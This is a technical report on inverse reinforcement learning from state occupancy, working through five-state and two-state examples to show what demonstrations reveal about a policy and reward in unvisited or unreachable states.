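# Inverse reinforcement learning from state occupancy, and the problem of unreachable states

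## Demonstrations, policies and the states they visit

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or choice, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL instead searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) suggested that IRL could let a machine learn a skill from someone who already has it, and let a scientist find out what a natural system is optimising. Economists infer preferences from choices over time in much the same way, using a method called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application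 of IRL they know of is a model of route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, which improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

A record of a car trip shows which way the driver turned at each junction on the route, but nothing about the junctions the driver never reached. Much IRL theory nevertheless assumes that the learner is given the whole policy of the demonstrator (the person or agent whose behaviour the learner observes, called the "expert" in many papers). A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that this assumption "can be unrealistic if some states are unreachable from the initial distribution". In their set-up, a demonstration reveals only the state occupancy, which is how much of the time the demonstrator spends in each state,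 with later times counting for less. This raises the question of how much of the policy, and of the reward behind it, a learner can work out from state occupancy alone.

The objection applies more to theory than to practice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (2017) sorts earlier work by what the learner observes. It lists some work that assumes a known policy, but describes noise-free records of states and actions as "probably the most common formulation". Ng and Russell had already covered both cases. Two of their three algorithms need the entire policy, and the third works from a finite set of observed trajectories, which they considered more realistic. The strong assumption lasted longer in mathematical analysis. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) reviewed work on the full set of rewards compatible with a demonstrator. Most of it let the learner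 explore the environment and query the demonstrator anywhere, which they judged "far from being realistic".

### Markov decision processes and a five-state example

Nearly all of this work models sequential choice as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a starting distribution μ over the states, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

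Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, gives the example of an engine that is either good or worn, which its owner can keep or replace. Keeping a good engine earns 1 and wears it out half the time, keeping a worn one earns 0.2, and replacing costs 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the best policy keeps a good engine and replaces a worn one. Both states recur under this policy, so a long enough demonstration shows all of it. If good behaviour in an MDP avoids some states, demonstrations don't show what the policy does in them.

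A five-state MDP is enough to show this. The agent always starts in S, and the other states are L, R, G and U. There are two actions, a and b, transitions are deterministic, and the reward depends only on the state. The discount factor is again 0.9.

| State | Action a leads to | Action b leads to | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (start) | L | R | 0 |
| L | L | L | 1 |
| R | R | G | 0 |
| G | G | G | 1.1 |
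| U | L | G | 0 |

L and G are absorbing, so an agent that enters either one never leaves. No action in any state leads to U.

The return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards, r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …, and an agent tries to maximize the expected return. With γ = 0.9, a reward is worth nine tenths as much if it comes one step later, so a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to a finite return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

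An agent that takes a in S goes to L and collects a reward of 0 now and 1 at every later step, for a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent that takes b in S and b again in R reaches G, where the reward per step is higher than in L, but it arrives one step later, so its return is only 0.81 × 11 = 8.91. An agent that takes b and then stays in R gets no reward. The best plan from S is therefore to go to L. The demonstrator does this, so it never visits G.

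The IRL problem is to recover as much of r as possible from the demonstrator's behaviour, given the rest of the MDP or an estimate of it. This requires an assumption about how behaviour depends on reward. The simplest is that the demonstrator acts optimally, as in the example. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list two common alternatives. In one, the demonstrator is noisy, more likely to take actions of higher value but never certain to. In the other, the demonstrator trades some reward for randomness.

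### State occupancy

For a policy π, the state occupancy of a state s is

η(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s),  t = 0, 1, 2, …

where P(sₜ = s) is the probability that an agent who starts from μ and follows π is in s at time t. The weights γᵗ add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor in front makes the occupancies of all the states add up to 1. There is also a more physical way to read the formula. Suppose that at each time, counting the start, the process ends with probability 1 − γ. Then η(s) is the chance that it ends in s.

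The demonstrator is in S at time 0 and in L ever after. Its occupancy is therefore 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 in S and 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9 in L, with 0 everywhere else. The two other ways of behaving from S give different vectors:

| Behaviour from S | S | L | R | G | U | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to L (the demonstrator) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Go through R to G | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0 | 8.91 |
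| Go to R and stay | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In larger problems nobody sums the series by hand. Write T(s, s′) for the chance that the policy moves the agent from s to s′ in one step. The occupancy then satisfies a balance equation,

η(s′) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σₛ η(s) T(s, s′),

in which the first term is weight from starting in s′ and the second is weight flowing in from the previous step. For L this gives 0 + 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.9, as it should. With μ and η as row vectors the solution is η = (1 − γ) μ (I − γT)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.

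Amin and colleagues start the sum at t = 1, with weight γᵗ⁻¹, because in their model the reward arrives after the transition. This leaves out the starting moment, so the demonstrator above has occupancy 1 in L and 0 in S. The vector that starts at t = 0 is η = (1 − γ)μ + γη′, where η′ is their vector and (1 − γ)μ adds the start back in. The choice doesn't affect which policy is best (under their count, going to L scores 1, against 0.99 for G), but it changes what a zero means. With their sum, an agent can start in S and still have zero occupancy there. When the sum starts at t = 0, as it does in this report and in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), a zero means that the agent is never in the state. The states with occupancy above zero, S and L in this example, make up the support of the policy.

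A finer record counts pairs of state and action. The state-action occupancy is

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) = η(s) π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes a in s. Adding up d(s, a) over the actions gives back η(s), which is why *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes state occupancy as the marginal of state-action occupancy. The demonstrator has d(S, a) = 0.1 and d(S, b) = 0. State occupancy alone lists where the agent was and leaves out what it did there. In S this loses nothing, since only action a leads to L. In L both actions have the same effect, and no record of states could show which one the demonstrator takes.

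Occupancy matters for IRL because it separates behaviour from reward. Write the expected return J(π) as a sum over times and states, then change the order of summation:

J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ P(sₜ = s) r(s) = Σₛ r(s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σₛ r(s) η(s).

The expected return is the inner product of the reward vector and the occupancy vector, divided by 1 − γ. For the demonstrator, the inner product is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, and dividing by 0.1 gives the return of 9. If the reward also depends on the action, the same calculation works with d(s, a) in place of η(s). Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state too, so their occupancy has an entry for every triple of state, action and next state. They also leave out the factor 1 − γ, so their return equals the inner product.

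A learner who has the occupancy can calculate the demonstrator's return under any candidate reward with one multiplication, without simulating anything or knowing what the policy prescribes in states of zero occupancy. Rewards in those states are multiplied by zero, so they have no effect on the demonstrator's return. They can still affect how the demonstrator compares with other policies, because another policy might visit those states.

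### Optimal from the start and optimal everywhere

Calling the demonstrator optimal can mean two things. A policy is start-optimal if it earns the highest expected return from the starting distribution, whatever it prescribes in states it never reaches. The stronger condition is being optimal everywhere, which requires the policy to choose a best action in every state, visited or not. Rawat notes the standard result that every finite discounted MDP has at least one policy that is optimal everywhere.

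In the example, a policy can be start-optimal without being optimal at R and U. An agent in R should take b, which is worth 0.9 × 11 = 9.9. An agent in U should also take b, which is worth 9.9 against 9 for the alternative. The policy that is optimal everywhere therefore takes a in S and b in both R and U. But a policy that takes a in S never reaches R or U. There are eight ways to choose an action for each of S, R and U (the choice makes no difference in L and G). The four that take a in S are all start-optimal, with a return of 9 and the same occupancy, but only one is optimal everywhere. Two of the other three would stay in R forever and earn nothing if they were placed there.

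Papers use different terms for these two senses of optimality. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses "optimal" for the first sense and "uniformly optimal" for the second. Skalse and Abate reserve "optimal" for policies that take only optimal actions in every state, and point out that a policy can maximise expected return and still act badly in states it visits with probability 0. Kim and colleagues measure how far an occupancy falls short of the best inner product that any policy can reach from the same start; going through R to G falls short by 0.9 − 0.891 = 0.009. This measures start-optimality, since two policies with the same occupancy always get the same score. Amin and colleagues mix the two senses. They assume the demonstrator's policy is optimal in every state, but reveal only its occupancy, which cannot confirm this.

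The two senses coincide when the starting distribution μ gives every state positive weight. Expected return is the average of the policy's values in each state, weighted by μ. Some policy attains the best possible value in every state, so a policy that falls short in any state with positive weight has a lower average than that policy. If the example started in a state drawn at random from all five, a start-optimal policy would have to take b in both R and U.

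With a narrower start, a start-optimal policy can still be suboptimal in some states, but only in those it never visits, since a better action in a visited state would raise its return. Lazzati and colleagues therefore argue that IRL should require only the weaker sense of optimality. They write that requiring the demonstrator to be optimal in states never reached from the start is "unnecessary (and even impossible)" if the learned reward will only be used to train a policy that does well from that same start. The argument depends on that last condition, because a learned reward that leads to bad actions in R would not affect an agent that starts in S but could reduce the return of one that starts in R by the full 9.9.

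### Why a state can be missing

A state can be missing from a demonstration for different reasons, which call for different remedies. U is unreachable, meaning that no policy can get there from the start. This depends only on the transition probabilities and the starting distribution, so a learner who knows both can establish it without seeing a demonstration. R and G are unvisited, meaning that some policy could reach them but the demonstrator's policy never does.

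Amin and colleagues doubted that a demonstration reveals the full policy, since some states may be unreachable, but a demonstration also leaves out reachable states that the demonstrator never visits. Skalse and Abate assume that every state is reachable, mainly for convenience, and observe that one can remove any that are not. Removing U does no harm as long as the agent always starts in S, but the occupancy is still zero at R and G. Unlike U, those two states matter to the demonstrator's choice, because taking b would have led to R.

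An unsampled state is one that the demonstrator's policy sometimes visits but that is missing from the recorded data. The flawless demonstrator of the example produces none, provided that the recordings run past the first step. Suppose the demonstrator instead takes b in S by mistake once in a hundred trips, then continues from R to G. R now has a true occupancy of 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0009. In 50 independent trips, the chance that none passes through R is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. With 500 trips it falls below 1 per cent. Short recordings can also leave states unsampled. If each recording stops after the first move, G never appears, however many trips the learner collects.

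A zero in the true occupancy vector therefore means that the state is unreachable or that the demonstrator avoids it, and the transition probabilities determine which. A zero in an occupancy vector estimated from recordings may also mean that the recordings missed the state by chance. More recordings from S will eventually correct such a miss if they run long enough, but they will never show what the original demonstrator would do in R or U.

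## What is assumed when the whole policy is known

Much of IRL theory builds on a theorem that Ng and Russell proved in 2000 for rewards that depend only on the state. The theorem gives an exact test of whether a candidate reward makes a known policy optimal in every state. It requires the complete policy, including the actions in R and U that no recording from S would show.

### Ng and Russell's condition

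Write the reward as a vector r with one entry per state. (Many papers call this vector R, which is the name of a state here.) Let P_a be the matrix whose row for state s holds the probability of each next state after action a. Let P_π be the matrix made up of the rows for the actions that the policy π takes. The value V(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. It equals the reward in s plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next, a relation known as the Bellman equation:

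V = r + γP_π V, and therefore V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r.

Suppose the agent takes action a once and follows π from then on. Its expected return, again listed by starting state, is r + γP_a V. If π is optimal everywhere, this one-off change can't help in any state, so r + γP_π V ≥ r + γP_a V in every entry. Cancelling r, dividing by γ (which has to be above zero) and substituting for V gives the condition:

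(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a.

Conversely, if changing the action once doesn't help in any state, the policy is optimal. In that case V(s) is the maximum over actions of r(s) plus the discounted value of the next state, and only the optimal values satisfy that equation in every state.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) states the theorem in this form and notes that the inequality applies to each component separately. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) writes out the rows, one for each state and each action that the policy doesn't take there, so n states and k actions give n(k − 1) inequalities. Each row requires the policy's action in one state to be at least as good as one particular alternative. A learner who doesn't know the policy's action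 in some state can't write down the rows for that state.

In the five-state example, the policy that is optimal everywhere takes a in S and b in both R and U. Its values are V(L) = 10r_L, V(G) = 10r_G and V(R) = r_R + 9r_G. With two actions there is one row per state:

| State | Policy's action | What the row requires | Simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | a | V(L) ≥ V(R) | 10r_L ≥ r_R + 9r_G |
| L | either | 0 ≥ 0 | nothing |
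| R | b | V(G) ≥ V(R) | r_G ≥ r_R |
| G | either | 0 ≥ 0 | nothing |
| U | b | V(G) ≥ V(L) | r_G ≥ r_L |

The true reward satisfies the inequalities, with 10 ≥ 9.9, 1.1 ≥ 0 and 1.1 ≥ 1. The rewards of S and U appear in none of the rows, because an agent can't return to either state and so collects the same reward there whatever it does.

Amin and Singh prove that adding a constant to every state's reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Except in the trivial case where L, R and G all have the same reward, we can therefore set r_R = 0 and r_L = 1. The three inequalities then restrict r_G to between 1 and 10/9 (about 1.11), and its true value is 1.1. So the full policy would nearly determine the reward of G, a state the demonstrator never visits.

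Recordings from S show only the action taken in S, which isn't enough to write the row for S. That row compares L with R, and the value of R depends on what the policy does there. V(R) is r_R + 9r_G if the policy goes on to G, and 10r_R if it stays, in which case the row for S becomes r_L ≥ r_R. So when the action in a state is missing, the learner loses the rows for that state, and rows for visited states can be left undetermined as well.

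### Choosing one reward

A reward of zero everywhere passes the test for any policy, so an algorithm needs a further rule for choosing. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell's first algorithm chooses the reward that maximises the gap between the policy's action and the next best one, summed over all states, minus a penalty on the absolute size of the rewards. With the inequalities above as constraints, this is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The second algorithm does much the same for large state spaces, with the reward written as a weighted sum of known features.

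The sum gives each state the same weight, whether or not the demonstrator goes there. In the example the gaps are 10r_L − r_R − 9r_G in S, r_G − r_R in R and 10r_G − 10r_L in U. They add up to 2r_G − 2r_R, so r_L drops out. If rewards have to lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty is small, the solution is r_G = 1, r_R = −1 and r_L = 0.8. The gap in S is then 8 + 1 − 9 = 0, which allows wider gaps in R and U. An agent trained on this reward would be indifferent between going to L and going through R to G, although that is the only real choice the demonstrator was seen to make.

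The third algorithm, which uses sampled trajectories, avoids this. Vaidyanath's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of Ng and Russell's paper, describes its steps. The algorithm assumes a single start state and begins with the demonstrator's trajectories and one random policy. It finds the feature weights that maximize the demonstrator's estimated return from the start state minus the random policy's, with any shortfall counted double. It then computes the best policy for the resulting reward, adds it to the policies compared with the demonstrator's, and repeats until the user is satisfied.

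The method compares only returns from the start state, so it tests whether the demonstrator is start-optimal and never uses what the demonstrator would do in states it doesn't visit. It does need to be able to simulate other policies and find the best policy for any given reward.

### Why the assumption persists

Researchers assume a known policy partly because it is mathematically convenient. The rewards that fit a known policy are exactly those that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. Amin and Singh point out that when the rewards have upper and lower limits, these inequalities define a convex polytope, a region with flat faces that standard algorithms handle well. Most of their paper assumes a known policy, though they considered this "too strong" for many applications and also defined a version for trajectories. A year later, they and Jiang proposed state occupancy.

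Another group of papers lets the learner query the demonstrator's policy directly. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023), the learner can choose any state and receive a sample of the demonstrator's action there, and can choose any state and action and receive a sample of the next state. The goal is to find the feasible reward set, which contains all rewards under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal from every state. The paper proves a lower bound on the number of queries that any algorithm needs. The bound grows with the cube of the task's length and, for large problems, with the square of the number of states. Querying every state equally often matches it up to logarithmic factors. Bounds this tight are hard to get when the demonstrator chooses which states the learner sees.

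Whether such queries make sense depends on the demonstrator. If it is a computer program, the learner can run it on any state. A driver can say what they would do at a junction they never pass, but they might act differently at the wheel. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, note that earlier definitions of the feasible set assume the demonstrator's policy exists in every state and at every stage. Their own definition requires only that the demonstrator be start-optimal.

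A sample-size guarantee can also depend on assumptions about reachability. Komanduru and Honorio take the policy as known and estimate only the transition probabilities. Their guarantee for data collected from a fixed start assumes that every state can be reached from there in one step with probability at least α, and the required number of samples is proportional to 1/α. In the example, G is two steps from S and U can't be reached at all, so α is zero and the guarantee gives no finite sample size.

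### Demonstrators who sometimes take every action

The assumption is most defensible for noisy demonstrators. If a demonstrator takes every action with some probability in every state, over enough trips it visits every state any policy could reach, and the learner can estimate its policy by counting. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use this argument for a single long trajectory, provided the agent can get from any state to any other. Their estimate of π(a | s) is the fraction of visits to s in which the agent took a.

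Their demonstrator maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s, a) + λH(π(· | s)). H is the entropy, a measure of how random the choice of action is, and λ > 0 sets how much reward the agent will give up for randomness. Let v(s) be the best achievable value from s, with the entropy bonuses included. The optimal policy is then

π(a | s) = exp((r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − v(s)) / λ),

where the sum runs over next states s′. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives an identity for the reward:

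r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v, exactly one reward produces the policy π and has v as its value function. The policy therefore fixes the reward up to one free number per state. If rewards in the example could depend on the action, there would be ten of them, and the policy's five independent probabilities would leave five numbers free. A second environment that differs enough from the first can determine the rewards up to a constant added to all of them.

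Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, shows that the same identity applies to a standard economic model in which the agent always takes the best option, but its preferences include random shocks that the observer can't see. If the shocks follow a particular distribution and λ = 1, the two models give identical action probabilities, so no record of states and actions could be used to distinguish them.

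The identity uses log π(a | s) for every action in every state. For the flawless demonstrator in the example, it fails in S, where action b has probability zero and its logarithm is undefined. For a noisy demonstrator, it works on the reachable states alone, because every state that follows a reachable state is also reachable. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theory to continuous states and actions and describes the remaining ambiguity in terms of trajectories. It uses an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. A change to the reward preserves the distribution of optimal trajectories if and only if the change, treated as a reward by itself, gives zero advantage to the actions along those trajectories. Any change to the reward in U meets this condition, because no trajectory from S passes through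 U.

A noisy demonstrator can reveal a lot. Suppose λ = 1 in the example, and the learner knows that rewards depend only on the state. Subtracting the identity for action b in S from the identity for action a gives

λ log(π(a | S) / π(b | S)) = γ(v(L) − v(R)).

The odds in S measure how much more L is worth than R, and the odds in R measure how much more G is worth than R. This demonstrator takes a in S with probability 0.627 and b in R with probability 0.805, so the log-odds are 0.52 and 1.42. Dividing their difference, 0.90, by γ gives v(G) − v(L) = 1. An agent in L or G collects the same reward (and the same entropy bonus) forever, so the difference per step is a tenth of that. The learner therefore correctly infers that r_G − r_L = 0.1 without any data from U.

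But this depends on the amount of noise. With λ = 0.01, the demonstrator would take b in S about once in 15,000 trips. After reaching R, it would stay there with probability below 10⁻⁴³. In theory the learner still sees every action eventually, but no real data set would show the demonstrator staying in R. The argument from noise is weakest for nearly optimal demonstrators, the ones people usually want to learn from.

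### Deleting unreachable states

U stays unreachable even with noise. Skalse and Abate suggest deleting such states. Two of the three kinds of demonstrator they study take every action with some probability, so after the deletion, a long enough record would in principle show their whole policy. The record would still be incomplete for the third kind, the optimal demonstrator, because R and G remain after the deletion and it never visits them.

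Deleting U doesn't change any return from S, but it removes a row from Ng and Russell's condition. With r_R = 0 and r_L = 1 as before, the rows for S and R allow any r_G between 0 and 10/9. The row for U had raised the lower limit to 1, because U is the only state in which the agent chooses directly between L and G, and its action there implies that G is worth at least as much as L.

The effect on the first algorithm is larger. Without U, the gaps add up to 10r_L − 2r_R − 8r_G, and the linear programme gives r_L = 1 and r_R = r_G = −1. G, which had the highest reward of the three before the deletion, now ties with R for the lowest. Both reward functions make going to L optimal from S, but only the original would lead an agent that started in U to the right place.

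None of this applies to the demonstrator with λ = 1. Its choices in S and R already imply the difference between L and G, so its choices in U would add no information. How much information is lost in the deletion therefore depends on the model of the demonstrator as well as on the map of the states.

### Filling in a missing action

A learner who has an algorithm for complete policies and data from only some states may be tempted to fill in the rest. Either action in R and either action in U would fit the demonstrator's trips from S, but the condition treats the four completions very differently:

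| Action filled in at R | Action filled in at U | Rewards that pass, with r_R = 0 and r_L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| b (go to G) | b (go to G) | r_G from 1 to 1.11 |
| b (go to G) | a (go to L) | r_G from 0 to 1 |
| a (stay) | a (go to L) | r_G at most 0 |
| a (stay) | b (go to G) | none |

Only the first row contains the true value of 1.1. Filling in "stay" at R assumes that staying is a best action there, which requires r_R ≥ r_G. But the true r_R is 0 and the true r_G is 1.1, so the guess rules out the true reward. More data from S can't correct this, because the data never cover R.

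The last row gives a worse result. Staying in R requires r_R ≥ r_G, going to G from U requires r_G ≥ r_L, and going to L from S now requires r_L ≥ r_R. Together these force L, R and G to have the same reward, so every policy is optimal. An agent trained on such a reward might go from S to R and stay there, for a true return of 0, whereas the demonstrator earned 9. The action filled in at U is correct, so the error comes from the wrong guess at R, a state the demonstrator never visited. Because of that guess, the learned reward gives no reason to prefer L to R at S, where the learner did observe the demonstrator's choice.

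*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) calls the feasible set "unstable" because changing the demonstrator's action in one state can shrink the set from a continuum of rewards to a single reward, or do the reverse.

Spreading the probability evenly is a stronger claim, although it looks more cautious. Metelli and colleagues do this in their estimator, giving each of the A actions probability 1/A in any state without samples. Their guess is temporary because the learner later queries every state, but with recordings from S it would be permanent. An even split in a forecast can express ignorance, but under the assumption of optimality it means that the demonstrator is indifferent. A policy that is optimal everywhere gives positive probability only to best actions, so an even split in R means that staying and leaving are equally good, and therefore that r_R = r_G. An even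 split in U means that r_L = r_G. Together they again leave only rewards with r_L = r_R = r_G.

It is safer to leave the missing actions unspecified. Amin and Singh's version for trajectories accepts a reward if at least one way of completing the policy makes it optimal, so the true reward stays in the set of accepted rewards even when what the demonstrator would do in R is unknown.

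## Recovering a policy from an occupancy measure

A learner that knows the demonstrator's state-action occupancy can recover the demonstrator's policy in every state the demonstrator visits, but a learner that knows only the state occupancy may not be able to recover it even in those states. Both results follow from a set of linear equations that every occupancy satisfies.

### The Bellman flow constraints

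Take a vector x with one non-negative entry x(s, a) for each pair of state and action. It can be the state-action occupancy of a policy only if, for every state s,

Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) p(s | s′, a′),

where the last sum runs over all pairs of a previous state s′ and action a′. These equations are the Bellman flow constraints, and they express a conservation of visits. The left side is the weight that leaves s, since an agent in s always takes some action. The right side is the weight that arrives in s, either because the agent starts there or because it moves in from another state. The factor γ is there because the process has a chance of 1 − γ of ending before each move.

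The balance equation for η given earlier has the same form, but it contains the policy's transition matrix T. The flow constraints depend only on the environment, so one set of equations covers all policies. In lecture slides, Cevher (2025) counts |S||A| unknowns, |S| equations and |S||A| non-negativity conditions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Summing the equations over all states gives X = (1 − γ) + γX, where X is the sum of all the unknowns, so any solution sums to 1.

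In the five-state example, no action leads to U and the agent never starts there, so the constraints make x zero at U. For G they require x(G) = 0.9 (x(R, b) + x(G)), where x(G) is the sum over both actions and the zero terms for U are omitted. This simplifies to x(G) = 9x(R, b). A vector with 0.1 in S, 0.5 in L and 0.4 in G isn't the occupancy of any policy, because an agent can only get to G through R, where this vector is zero.

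### Dividing to get the policy

The constraints are also sufficient. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, prove as their Theorem 2 that every x satisfying them is the occupancy of the policy

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b).

The policy's probability for an action in a state is the action's occupancy weight divided by the total weight of all actions in that state. The factor 1 − γ, omitted here, cancels in the division.

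The proof starts from a fixed policy π. The weight on a pair (s, a) has to be the fraction π(a | s) of everything that arrives in s:

x(s, a) = π(a | s) [(1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) p(s | s′, a′)].

Separating the first time step from the later ones in the definition of π's occupancy shows that the occupancy solves this system. The solution is unique. The difference between any two solutions satisfies the same system without the starting term, and the right side of that system has a total absolute size at most γ times that of the difference. Since the two sides are equal and γ < 1, the difference is zero.

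If x satisfies the flow constraints and π is defined by the division above, then x(s, a) equals π(a | s) times the weight leaving s. The flow constraints make the weight leaving s equal to the weight arriving there, so x solves the system for π and must be its occupancy.

In the earlier example, the demonstrator takes b in S by mistake once in a hundred trips and then continues to G. Its occupancy has x(S, a) = 0.099 and x(S, b) = 0.001, so the division gives probabilities of 0.99 for a and 0.01 for b. In R, x(R, a) = 0 and x(R, b) = 0.0009, so the policy always takes b there. R holds less than a thousandth of the total weight, but if the occupancy is exact, it still determines the policy in R.

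The theorem lets an algorithm search over occupancies instead of policies. Because the constraints and the return are linear, many such searches are linear programmes. Syed and colleagues used one to find a policy at least as good as a demonstrator's when the true reward is an unknown weighted average of known functions. On a 128 × 128 grid, their method took 80 seconds to get within 5 per cent of the demonstrator's return, compared with 308 seconds for the fastest other method they tested.

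### Zero divided by zero

In a state the demonstrator never visits, every x(s, a) is zero and the formula gives 0/0. For the flawless demonstrator in the five-state example, the formula recovers action a in S and whatever the demonstrator does in L, but it is undefined in R, G and U.

Some statements of the theorem omit this. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) cites it for the claim that the policy obtained by division is "the only policy whose occupancy measure is ρ", where ρ is the state-action occupancy. The claim is true if the policy visits every state, but it fails in the example because policies that take a in S and differ only in R or U have the same occupancy.

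In the corrected version, two policies have the same state-action occupancy if and only if they agree in every state that one of them visits. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) prove in *Matching Multiple Experts* that policies with equal occupancies visit the same states and take each action there with the same probability. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) relies on the converse, that policies agreeing wherever the occupancy is positive share that occupancy, to compare the deterministic policies that fit one occupancy. The converse holds because an agent following either policy starts in a visited state and takes the same actions there, which lead to another visited state, so it never reaches a state where the policies differ. Both policies therefore earn the same return from that start under any reward function.

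Ho and Ermon's own results still hold after the correction, because their imitation algorithm matches occupancies and its objective depends only on behaviour in visited states. Other work explicitly defines the policy in states of zero occupancy. RL Theory's lecture notes, *The Fundamental Theorem*, use an arbitrary distribution over actions there. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give each action probability 1/|A| and call the choice arbitrary. This choice doesn't affect returns from the same start, but it can distort inferred rewards, because an even split would be treated as indifference between actions.

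The unvisited states can also matter when several agents act in the same environment. Bergerault and colleagues study learners who imitate a group of players in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own policy. They show that a learned policy can match the group's state-action occupancy exactly and still be far from an equilibrium, by an amount proportional to 1/(1 − γ). A player who deviates can take the game into unvisited states, and the demonstrations do not show how the group would respond there.

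### When the record has only states

Amin and colleagues require less than this, because their demonstrations reveal only the state occupancy. An example with two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, "stay" and "switch", shows what can go wrong. The agent starts in each state with probability ½.

| Policy | x(1, stay) | x(1, switch) | x(2, stay) | x(2, switch) | State occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
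| Always stay | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | (½, ½) |
| Always switch | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | (½, ½) |
| Switch half the time | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | (½, ½) |

Every policy visits both states, so there is no division by zero. However, "always stay" and "always switch" choose different actions in both states and have the same state occupancy, as does any policy that switches with the same probability in both states. The state-action occupancies in the middle columns do distinguish these policies.

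The ambiguity doesn't affect the return if the reward depends only on the state, as Amin and colleagues assume, because the return is then the inner product of the reward with the state occupancy. It can affect the return if the reward also depends on the action. For example, if each switch has a reward of −1, staying has a reward of 0, and γ = 0.9, then always staying has a return of 0 and always switching has a return of −10. Bergerault and colleagues construct a three-state game with rewards attached to the moves, in which two joint policies both spend a third of the time in each state, but one has an average reward of ⅔ per step and the other has an average of −1.

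Two different policies can have the same state occupancy at one discount factor but not at another. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with a single starting state s₁ and γ = ½. One agent goes to s₂ and then stays in s₃ forever, while another goes to s₃ and then stays in s₂ forever. Both have occupancy ½ in s₁ and ¼ in each of the other states. At γ = 0.9, the first agent has occupancy 0.09 in s₂ and 0.81 in s₃, and the second has the reverse. The thesis proves that, from a fixed starting state, two policies that choose one action per state have the same occupancy either at every discount factor or at only finitely many.

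The two-state example is harder to resolve. Because of the random start, the agent is in each state with probability ½ at every time step, whichever policy it follows. Changing the discount factor or counting visits separately for each time step therefore wouldn't distinguish the policies.

### Counting equations

Counting unknowns shows how general the problem is. Suppose the learner knows the starting distribution, the transition probabilities and η, and wants the |S||A| entries of x. Each state gives two equations, for 2|S| in total: the entries for its actions add up to η(s), and the weight arriving in it equals η(s). Summing either equation over all states gives the same result, that the entries of x sum to 1, so at most 2|S| − 1 of the equations are independent.

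With two actions there are 2|S| unknowns, at least one more than the equations can determine. With three actions there are at least |S| + 1 too many. The solution is sometimes still unique because no entry can be negative. In the five-state example, R has zero occupancy, so action b in S must have zero weight and the flawless demonstrator must take a there.

But suppose each state has at least two actions, and the demonstrator visits every state and takes every action some of the time. All the entries of x are then above zero, so the learner can change them slightly while still satisfying the equations and keeping every entry positive. By Theorem 2, the new vector is the occupancy of a different policy. The state occupancy of such a demonstrator therefore never determines its whole policy. Noise in the demonstrator's choices makes a long record of states and actions sufficient to recover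 the policy, but it doesn't do this for a record of states alone.

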